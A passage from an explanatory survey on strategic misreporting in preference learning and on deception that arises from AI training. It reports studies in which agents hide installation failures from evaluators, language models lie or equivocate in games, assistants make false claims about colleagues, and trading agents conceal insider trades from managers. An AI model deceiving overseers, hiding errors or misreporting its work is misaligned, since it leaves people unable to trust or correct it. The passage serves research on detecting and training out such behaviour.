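where β measures how much people care about their own actions compared with the robot's. If β is 0, people lose nothing by giving a misleading demonstration, and the paper shows that a standard IRL method is easy to mislead. The method looks for a reward function that would lead to the same average features as the demonstrations, such as the number of visits to each kind of place. A person who wants that average to reach a target multiplies the target by the number of people and subtracts what the others have demonstrated. This is the calculation that produced the request for 21, which is 3 × 9 − (2 + 4). On a grid no path may match the required total exactly, so the person takes the path that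 comes closest, which a computer can find quickly. The result is usually a demonstration that exaggerates the person's likes and dislikes.

Voters have more reason to vote honestly as β rises. Suppose each voter must first watch the film they vote for and cares about it as much as the film the group watches later, so β = 1. The third voter now gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 from voting honestly for C and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 from voting for B. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues consider every way of dividing one unit of value among the three films. A false vote can benefit voters with a third of these possible preferences when β = 0, but only a ninth when β = 1.

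With enough at stake, a false demonstration never pays, whatever rule the robot uses. If all rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, the condition is

β > M

because any demonstration that is not the person's own favourite loses at least 1, weighted by β, and the robot can give back at most M. (If the robot's task has several steps, the argument needs M to cover the reward of the whole task.) If rewards can take other values, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anybody's best and next-best option. For film values of at most 1 with a gap of 0.1, that means β above 10. The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, since β = 1 was enough in the vote above.

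The first paper has a version in which people take turns operating the robot. Each person chooses an option T times, the robot counts the option they chose most often as their vote, and it then carries out the winning option once. To cast a false vote, a person has to spend about half of their turns on something other than their favourite. If this loses at least ε a turn and the final decision is worth at most C, nobody gains from a false vote when

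T > 2C/ε

With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, more than 20 turns each are enough. Like the waiting period that screens out hostile users, the demonstrations make imitation burdensome.

Honest demonstrations still reveal only each person's favourite, which may not be enough to find the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that rewards each person for a given option only once. People who prefer earlier rewards will then demonstrate the options from best to worst, revealing their whole ranking. The robot still doesn't learn how much more they like one option than the next. In the worst case, the best possible total is larger than the robot's by a factor that grows roughly as the square root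 of the number of options.

Many people who teach AI systems have little at stake in their own demonstrations, and so have little reason to be honest. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The pranksters faced almost no consequences for their messages. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues argue that a bot that learned from people's work accounts would have avoided the problem, because offensive messages there have consequences. In their grid experiment, a strategic person had a reason to be honest only when their own reward counted about 100 times as much as the robot's actions.

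### People who label answers for a language model

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people, called labellers, pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a reward function to the choices and train the model to score highly on it. Labellers neither gain nor lose anything from the choice itself, so β is effectively 0. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who care about how the model will behave and choose their labels to influence it.

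In their model, each answer has a list of features and each labeller attaches a weight to every feature. An answer's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by the labeller's weights. Labellers choose between answers by the softmax rule, and a strategic labeller chooses as though they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if, for every labeller i and whatever the others do,

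expected reward of i when i labels by their true weights ≥ expected reward of i when i labels by any other weights

where both sides refer to the model that results from training, judged by i's true weights. The method is ε-strategyproof if a false report can gain a labeller at most ε.

Existing methods fail this test. Suppose one labeller cares only about humour and another only about caution, each with a weight of 1. A balanced answer scores 1/2 on both features, and a joke scores 3/4 on humour and 0 on caution. A method that maximises total reward chooses the balanced answer, because its total is 1 and the joke's is 3/4, and the first labeller gets 1/2. If that labeller pretends to dislike caution, with a weight of −1, the balanced answer's total falls to 1/2 and the method chooses the joke. The first labeller then gets 3/4 and the second gets 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar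 example for a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

One strategic labeller can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten labellers each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about humour. One answer scores almost 1 on accuracy. Another scores 0.01 on humour and almost 1 on emoji, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, the accurate answer wins, and the total reward is about 1. If the eleventh labeller claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, the second answer can win narrowly. The total true reward then falls to 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh labeller. This is a worst case, because it requires one person to be able to claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

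#### The median again, and its price

Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, or a tenth with ten labellers. Neither more data nor randomising improves this bound. For example, suppose each labeller has a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, all of them have the same second choice worth just under 1, and every other answer is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice has a total reward of nearly k. A rule that always follows one labeller picks that labeller's favourite, with a total of about 1, and a rule restricted to two answers can miss the shared choice altogether.

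To do better, the researchers restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows.

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately, choosing the weights that make their labels most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the labeller's reported weights.
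3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of weights in those regions.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The protection depends on the assumption that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then pushes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. Labellers are in effect voting up or down on each feature separately, and nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two options.

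The median loses this property when features come bundled together. Suppose three labellers give humour and caution weights of (1, 0.3), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), and the model must choose between the balanced answer and the joke. The median weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the balanced answer wins by 0.40 to 0.375. The first labeller would rather have the joke, which is worth 0.75 to them against 0.65. By claiming a weight of −1 on caution, they lower the median for caution to 0, and the joke wins. (The example is a new calculation.)

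Even under the assumption, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. With d features and n comparisons from each labeller, a false report can gain at most an amount of the order of

κ · √(d/n)

where κ is small if the comparisons cover the full range of policies the model might learn. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of the order of

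√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ* depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using the median in place of the mean, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of labellers. Twice as many labellers need four times as many comparisons each to keep it constant.

The first term is optimistic because the proof assumes that the median converges on the mean as labellers are added. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1 however many people the developer asks. The algorithm would then suppress a feature that people want on average.

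#### Models that answer by lottery

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that some simpler rules are exactly strategyproof. One of them answers each question as a labeller drawn at random would. If seven of ten labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the model gives A 70 per cent of the time. Each vote moves that probability by ten points, so a false vote only makes the labeller's preferred answer less likely.

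They also show that ordinary RLHF approaches this rule when the training questions resemble the ones the model will face and each labeller always picks the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. If labellers instead follow the softmax rule and sometimes pick the answer they like less, a labeller gains by hiding their doubts and always picking the same side.

This result is consistent with the examples about humour and caution. The methods in those examples estimate how strongly each labeller feels and then choose the single best answer, so a labeller can gain by overstating a preference. When a model instead answers in proportion to the votes, labellers have no strength of preference to overstate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF can in effect rank answers by a Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the others. A labeller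 who wants one answer to win then has a reason to mark down its closest rival. The incentive to lie therefore depends partly on whether the developer lets the model vary its answers or trains it to give only the top-scoring one.

The lottery can also reduce total reward. If nine people prefer A by 0.1 each and a tenth prefers B by 10, the total reward is far higher with B, but the model gives A nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such cases has no upper limit. In four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, they found that the loss was limited because no small group cared intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposed. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers did worse than if the model had answered at random. The calculation assumes that the recorded choices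 were honest, so it measures the loss from protecting against misreporting, not how often labellers lie.

### Misleading one's own program

People have a reason to lie to a shared system because it has to compromise between them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that people can often gain by lying even to a program that works for them alone. In their model, each user reports payoffs to a no-regret program, which then plays a long series of rounds against the other users' programs. Choosing what to report is therefore a game between the users, played before the programs start.

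In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms sell the same product, and each uses a program to choose how much to produce. The market price is 30 minus the total output, and each unit costs either firm 15 to make. (Prices, costs and quantities here are 30 times those in the paper.) In the long run, no-regret programs settle on the equilibrium of the game defined by the costs the firms report to them.

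| Costs reported | Output of each firm | Price | True profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 (honest) | 5 and 5 | 20 | 25 and 25 |
| 11.25 and 15 | 7.5 and 3.75 | 18.75 | 28.1 and 14.1 |
| 12 and 12 (equilibrium) | 6 and 6 | 18 | 18 and 18 |

If the first firm understates its cost, its program produces more than is profitable at the true cost. The rival's program learns to produce less in response, which more than makes up for the loss. The firm's output of 7.5 is exactly what it would announce as the leader in a Stackelberg game, so the false report lets it commit to that output. The rival can also misreport, and in equilibrium both report a cost of 12 and earn 18 each instead of 25, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

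The price falls from 20 to 18 and total output rises from 10 to 12. Buyers' surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, rises from 50 to 72, while the firms' combined profit falls from 50 to 36.

Kolumbus and Nisan give a different game in which both users end up better off than if they had been honest. In another group of games, which resemble matching pennies, each user can gain by lying if the other is honest, but in equilibrium both get exactly the payoffs they would have had from honesty.

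The strategy resembles that of an attacker who imitates another type in a Stackelberg game, except that the user's own program acts on the false payoffs automatically. The other user's program then adapts to a competitor with lower costs than the real one.

#### Auctions that reverse

A second-price auction can also lose its protection against false bids when programs bid for people. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated two programs that used multiplicative weights to bid for users who valued the item at 1 and 0.5. The program for the higher-value user won almost every auction and paid about 0.27 on average, a little over half of the 0.5 the seller would have received from truthful bids. The losing program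 earns nothing whether it bids 0.1 or 0.5, so it doesn't learn to bid 0.5.

A user who values the item at 0.4 can gain by misreporting that value. If the user is honest, their program always loses to one bidding for a user who values the item at 0.5. If the user reports a value of 1, the program wins at an average price of about 0.27, so the user gains about 0.13 on average.

The reverse happens in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid and people bidding for themselves have a reason to bid low. If the programs are mean-based and their bids settle into a stable pattern, the user with the higher value wins and pays roughly the other user's value. This is in effect a second-price auction, so each user does best to report their value honestly to their program. An advertiser may also prefer to misreport its budget to the program that bids for it, and *Incentive Compatibility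 in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) gives a second-price example.

### When strategic behaviour helps the learner

A learner can sometimes get information from people's strategic responses that it could not get from passive data. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that publishes a formula for scoring people, such as university applicants. Each applicant changes whichever feature raises their score most for the effort, and the learner later observes how well they do.

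Suppose that in past data, applicants with good school grades did well at university, and so did applicants whose parents drove expensive cars to the open day, but only grades affect results. If the two features always had the same value, a formula based on grades, cars or any weighted average of the two predicts equally well. Say the university weights them equally. An applicant who would score 1 on both features rents a better car, which raises the car feature to 3. The formula predicts 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, but the student's result is still 1. Of the formulas that fit the old data, only the one based entirely on grades also fits this student.

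The learner gets information only about features that people change, so it can get stuck with the wrong weights. In one of the paper's examples, a second feature matters twice as much as the first, but the initial formula favours the first, so everybody improves that one. If the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, it gives the second feature a weight of 0 and nobody ever improves it. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by having the learner put a large weight on features that nobody has changed yet. With this rule, the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of people so far.

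The benefit depends on whether the learner can check people's behaviour against a result they cannot fake. Bechavod and colleagues stress that the changes must be real, like studying for an exam. Cheating raises the mark without improving the student's knowledge, so it would make even a useful feature look worthless. A program that sets the volume of a shared speaker has no such result, because nothing it observes later would show whether the person who asked for 21 really wanted 9.

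## Deception that arises from training

Training can lead a system to mislead the people who judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this can happen when the people comparing examples of the system's behaviour see only part of that behaviour, because training may then favour behaviour that merely looks good. Here the system is the agent and the human evaluator is the learner, whereas these roles are reversed when people mislead a system they are teaching their preferences. The system need not initially aim to mislead anyone.

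### An evaluator who sees part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an evaluator who compares two runs of an agent but sees only a log of each. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief about what really happened, then tends to choose the run with the higher expected reward under that belief, following the softmax rule. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as though the evaluator had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns only the apparent reward of a run (up to a constant):

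G_obs(run) = the true reward, averaged over the runs that the evaluator thinks could lie behind the log

Training then looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs.

A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its runs look better than they are, counting 0 for any run that doesn't. Its underestimation error is the average amount by which its runs look worse than they are, counted in the same way. Compared with the truly best policy, another policy shows

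- deceptive inflation, if its overestimation error is higher and its average apparent reward is also higher;
- overjustification, if its underestimation error is lower and its average true reward is also lower.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour proving how much they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

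Suppose that the same events always produce the same log, that the policy RLHF selects is not truly the best, and that RLHF would not select the truly best one. Lang and colleagues prove that the selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The argument is short. For any policy,

average apparent reward − average true reward = overestimation error − underestimation error

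A policy's apparent reward minus its true reward equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher or its underestimation error lower. Higher overestimation error together with higher apparent reward is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error together with lower true reward is overjustification.

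In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, an attempt that succeeds half the time. The user's payoff is 1 with the driver alone, 11 if the second installation succeeds, and −4 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and hiding a failure this way lowers the payoff to −5.

When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. An evaluator who considers both equally likely values such a log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. A logged failure is worth −4, so hiding the failure raises the outcome's apparent value by 2 while making things worse for the user.

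| Policy | Average true reward | Average apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try the second program and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second program and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. It would select the open policy if the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, because a log that mentioned only the driver would then look worse than a recorded failure. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator, the agent's behaviour changed exactly at the predicted threshold.

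An evaluator's suspicion of hidden failures can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values the resulting log at −4.4. The evaluator values an attempt that hides errors at −2.9 on average and an open attempt at −2.5, its true value. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, even though it will probably fail, because only an open attempt shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

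An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and applied Bayes' theorem would not be vulnerable. If the agent hid errors, the evaluator would recognise a log that mentioned only the driver as a failure, and would correctly estimate the value of hiding errors as 3. In general, a learner who knows the agent's strategy is right on average. This offers little help during training, because the policy keeps changing and the evaluator would have to keep up with it.

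Developers could instead correct for what the evaluator doesn't see if they knew what the evaluator would believe after every possible log. They would look for a reward function that explains the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes recovers the true reward of every run, up to a constant, but not in the driver example. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function can therefore fit the data perfectly while giving an enormous value to success with messages suppressed, and an agent trained on that function would suppress them. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it three times. In one of those three, the data were consistent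 with more than one answer, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

### Early experiments

The theorem describes what a perfectly trained agent would do. Experiments in 2022 and 2023 tested whether agents in small games would learn to mislead, and whether changing their training could prevent it.

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game called Rescue the General. In the main version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green soldier collects points by cutting wood. Soldiers see only a few squares around them and cannot talk. The red soldier can see the roles of the soldiers in view, but the others have to guess who is on which side.

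In half of the training runs, red earned only the game's own rewards. In the other half, it also earned a bonus for actions that should make other players less likely to think it was red. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = (probability that a red soldier would take this action) / (average probability over all roles, weighted by what the other player believes)

ρ is the factor by which a Bayesian observer would multiply its probability that the soldier is red. Suppose a blue player believes a soldier is red with probability 0.2, and the soldier does something that a red soldier would do with probability 0.1 and any other soldier with probability 0.4. Then ρ is 0.1/0.34, or 0.29. The blue player's probability should fall from 0.2 to about 0.06, and red earns a bonus of 1.2. If the other player already knows the soldier's role, ρ is 1 and there is no bonus. Red had to estimate these values from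 its own prediction of what others believed about it, which is one layer of nested belief. The researchers scaled the bonus to make up about a quarter of red's reward.

At the end of training, blue players gave other soldiers' true roles an average probability of 0.62 when red had trained with the bonus and 0.71 when it had not. A blue player who only counted how many soldiers each side had would have scored 0.66. The margins of error were 0.07 to 0.08, so it isn't certain that blue players did worse against a deceptive red soldier than they would have by counting alone. Red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 with the bonus, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10. Blue took longer to learn how to win but eventually did as well as it had without the bonus.

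Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, although the game gave it an obvious reason to. The researchers suggest that hiding was worth less than they had expected, or that an effective way of hiding was too hard to find. The green soldier, which had no bonus and no stake in the general, became more deceptive over time. The researchers suspect that red was posing as green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from shooting it.

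Sahbane and colleagues removed the incentive to deceive. In their game between a defender and an attacker, a weak defender gains by defending only because the attacker sees this and stays away. Always defending earns the defender 2.9 on average, while the honest policy of defending only when strong earns 2.8, so an unmodified agent learns to deceive. Their first method changes training so that the defender's reward no longer depends on how the attacker responds to it. The agent then learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

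Cutting the link also removes every other kind of influence, including teaching and persuasion. In the other game, where a learner bets on the number the agent reports, the agent is paid only through the bet. With the link cut, the agent has no reason to report any particular number and learns nothing. RLHF has the same structure, because all of the agent's reward passes through the evaluator's judgement.

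Their second method, called shielding, leaves the link in place. Training must start from a policy known to be honest. Whenever it finds a better policy, a program accepts that policy only if it is not deceptive under Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's definition. In both games the agent earned as much as an honest agent could, but the learner's strategy was fixed throughout.

### Language models in 2026

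Researchers who test finished language models usually can't change how the models were trained, so they vary the situation instead. Their experiments show when a model misleads others but not which part of its training caused this.

The incentive to deceive is clearest when the instructions assign a deceptive role. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* between copies of Meta's Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates who complete tasks, and a few are impostors who win by killing crewmates without being voted out. The prompt told each player its role, its objective and the rules. Google's Gemini then classified 91.2 per cent of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2 per cent as false statements.

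Gemini agreed with human judges on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 remarks. But the paper also reports these types of deception for crewmates, who have no role to hide, so some of the equivocation may be ordinary vagueness. Deceptive remarks were more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, although such games also contain more discussion. None of the types reliably predicted who won.

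In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the incentive to deceive into the payoffs and also told each agent to "maximize your outcome". Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote down a plan, publicly announced an action and then chose one. The researchers could compare the three directly, so they needed no judge. When an agent broke its announcement, they counted this as premeditated if its private plan had already named a different action from the one it announced.

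In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did not do what it had announced 96.7 per cent of the time in this game, but only 15.3 per cent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort made by any player. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0 and 61.9 per cent of its announcements, depending on the game. Where broken announcements were most common, the models had already planned over 90 per cent of them privately.

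An agent can break an announcement without deceiving anyone. The GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs in the Diner's Dilemma through all ten rounds, and they rated one another's trustworthiness at about 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the later announcements can't have fooled many of them. When Llama 4 Maverick played with copies of itself, it broke its announcements slightly more often, 98.4 per cent of the time, but by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Its copies all ended up better off than if they had all ordered the expensive meal, so it is hard to see what they gained from the false announcements.

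The damage was clearer in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. When the Claude agents announced the cheap meal, Llama ordered it, but they ordered the expensive one. Llama acted as a naive learner, and the gap remained after ten rounds of evidence. It did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing every announcement.

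In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), the incentive to deceive comes from conflicting goals rather than from a game or an instruction to win. Five copies of a model act as personal assistants to employees of a fictional company, who need to staff two tasks. Alice and Carol are the only data scientists available, and one of them must work with Bob. Their private messages reveal that both refuse to because Bob has harassed them. Their assistants have been told only to handle the staffing and not to reveal anything private, but another assistant keeps asking for the real reason behind each preference. An assistant therefore can't keep the secret, tell the truth and get its employee the task she wants all at once.

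Of 140 assistants running on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Among these,

- 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task;
- 66 said only true things but offered a substitute for the real reason;
- 28 did neither, mostly by declining to explain.

A language model applied these labels, and people reviewed the cases it labeled as deceptive. The labels leave out intention because the researchers did not think a model's written reasoning reliably showed its intentions.

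The assistants rarely got what they wanted by deception. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks staffed, because neither side would give way. Stricter confidentiality rules reduced the share of assistants that revealed the problem with Bob from 71 per cent with no rule to 1 per cent with a strict one, while the share that made false claims rose from 21 to 28 per cent. About 30 per cent of assistants made false claims whether or not they were told never to lie on the employee's behalf.

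#### Training against deception

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could make models more honest. Their agents managed a portfolio and received an illegal tip about a merger. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it. The researchers varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the pressure on the agents. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the agent traded on the tip, whether it concealed this in its report to the manager, and whether it kept up the deception when the manager asked directly.

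Single agents traded on the tip in 35 per cent of runs, and teams of three agents did so in 68 per cent. After trading, both concealed the reason about nine times in ten. Teams therefore deceived more often mainly because they were more likely to make the improper trade.

The researchers then trained the models on examples of honest answers unrelated to trading. After that they used a method called PACT. As the larger model writes, training moves its probabilities for each possible next word towards those of a smaller model already trained to be honest.

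| Runs in which the agents kept deceiving when asked | Original models | After honest examples | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Team of three | 62% | 30% | 15% |

On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, no model's score fell by more than 3.2 percentage points. PACT did not always reduce deception more than the honest examples alone. For one small model working in a team under a high risk of detection, the rate of persistent deception was 12 per cent after the honest examples alone and 14 per cent after PACT.

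Training on the honest examples reduced concealment mostly by making teams much less likely to trade on the tip. After that training, teams traded on the tip in 37 per cent of runs and concealed it in 32 per cent. Teams that made the trade therefore still concealed it about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent before.

### Role-play, error or strategy

A sceptic can object that these models are not deceiving anyone. On this view, a model told that it is an impostor produces an impostor's lines as an actor would, and an assistant's false claim may be a mistake.

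The objection that models are only role-playing applies most to *Among Us*, because the rules call for deception and every player expects it. It also applies somewhat to Shi and colleagues' games, where agents are prompted to plan their actions and their announcements separately, which hints that the two may differ. It applies less to the staffing exercise, where nobody asked for a lie, although some models remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Taraz and colleagues found that this suspicion did not suppress deception, which would be unsurprising if the models were treating the office as fiction. Both they and Shi and colleagues decline to treat their figures as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive.

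Whether a model is role-playing matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere, but not for whether its behaviour fits the formal definitions. The definition in *AI Deception* leaves out intention, and Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's definition tests for intention through behaviour alone, so an agent playing a liar can pass that test as easily as one that isn't role-playing.

A false statement made in error may not count as deception. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli exclude falsehoods that the agent itself believes, and *AI Deception* separates deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content without gaining anything from the listener's response. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the motive to deceive and checking whether the model still produces the falsehood.

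Taraz and colleagues did this in a variant of the staffing exercise. A colleague asks whether Alice is free at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposes 4 p.m. for the first meeting of the task that Alice wants to avoid. In eight of ten runs, Alice's assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cited the colleague's appointment as a fixed obstacle to taking the task. When the researchers removed Alice's grievance against Bob, the assistants usually asked the colleague to choose another time. If the assistants had been mistaken about the calendar, they would have made the same mistake in both versions. A stricter test of intention would keep the grievance but guarantee that Alice never had to work with Bob, then check whether the assistant still used the excuse. Results varied widely between models. Kimi K3 misled the others in every run of the main exercise but rarely used this excuse.

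The hardest cases to classify are assistants that persuaded themselves of a falsehood. Of the 41 that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 then rationalised away their doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Taraz and colleagues concede that this weakens the case for deception in the strict philosophical sense. Under the behavioural test of belief, an agent believes a claim only if it would have acted differently on learning that the claim was false. These assistants appear to fail that test, because they had already read that Alice was unprepared for the task and still said she was suited to it.

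How a false impression first arises may matter less in training than whether it is rewarded. In the driver example, an agent might first suppress an error message by accident or by imitating a careless programmer. The evaluator would still rate the run above one with a visible failure, and RLHF would make the behaviour more common.
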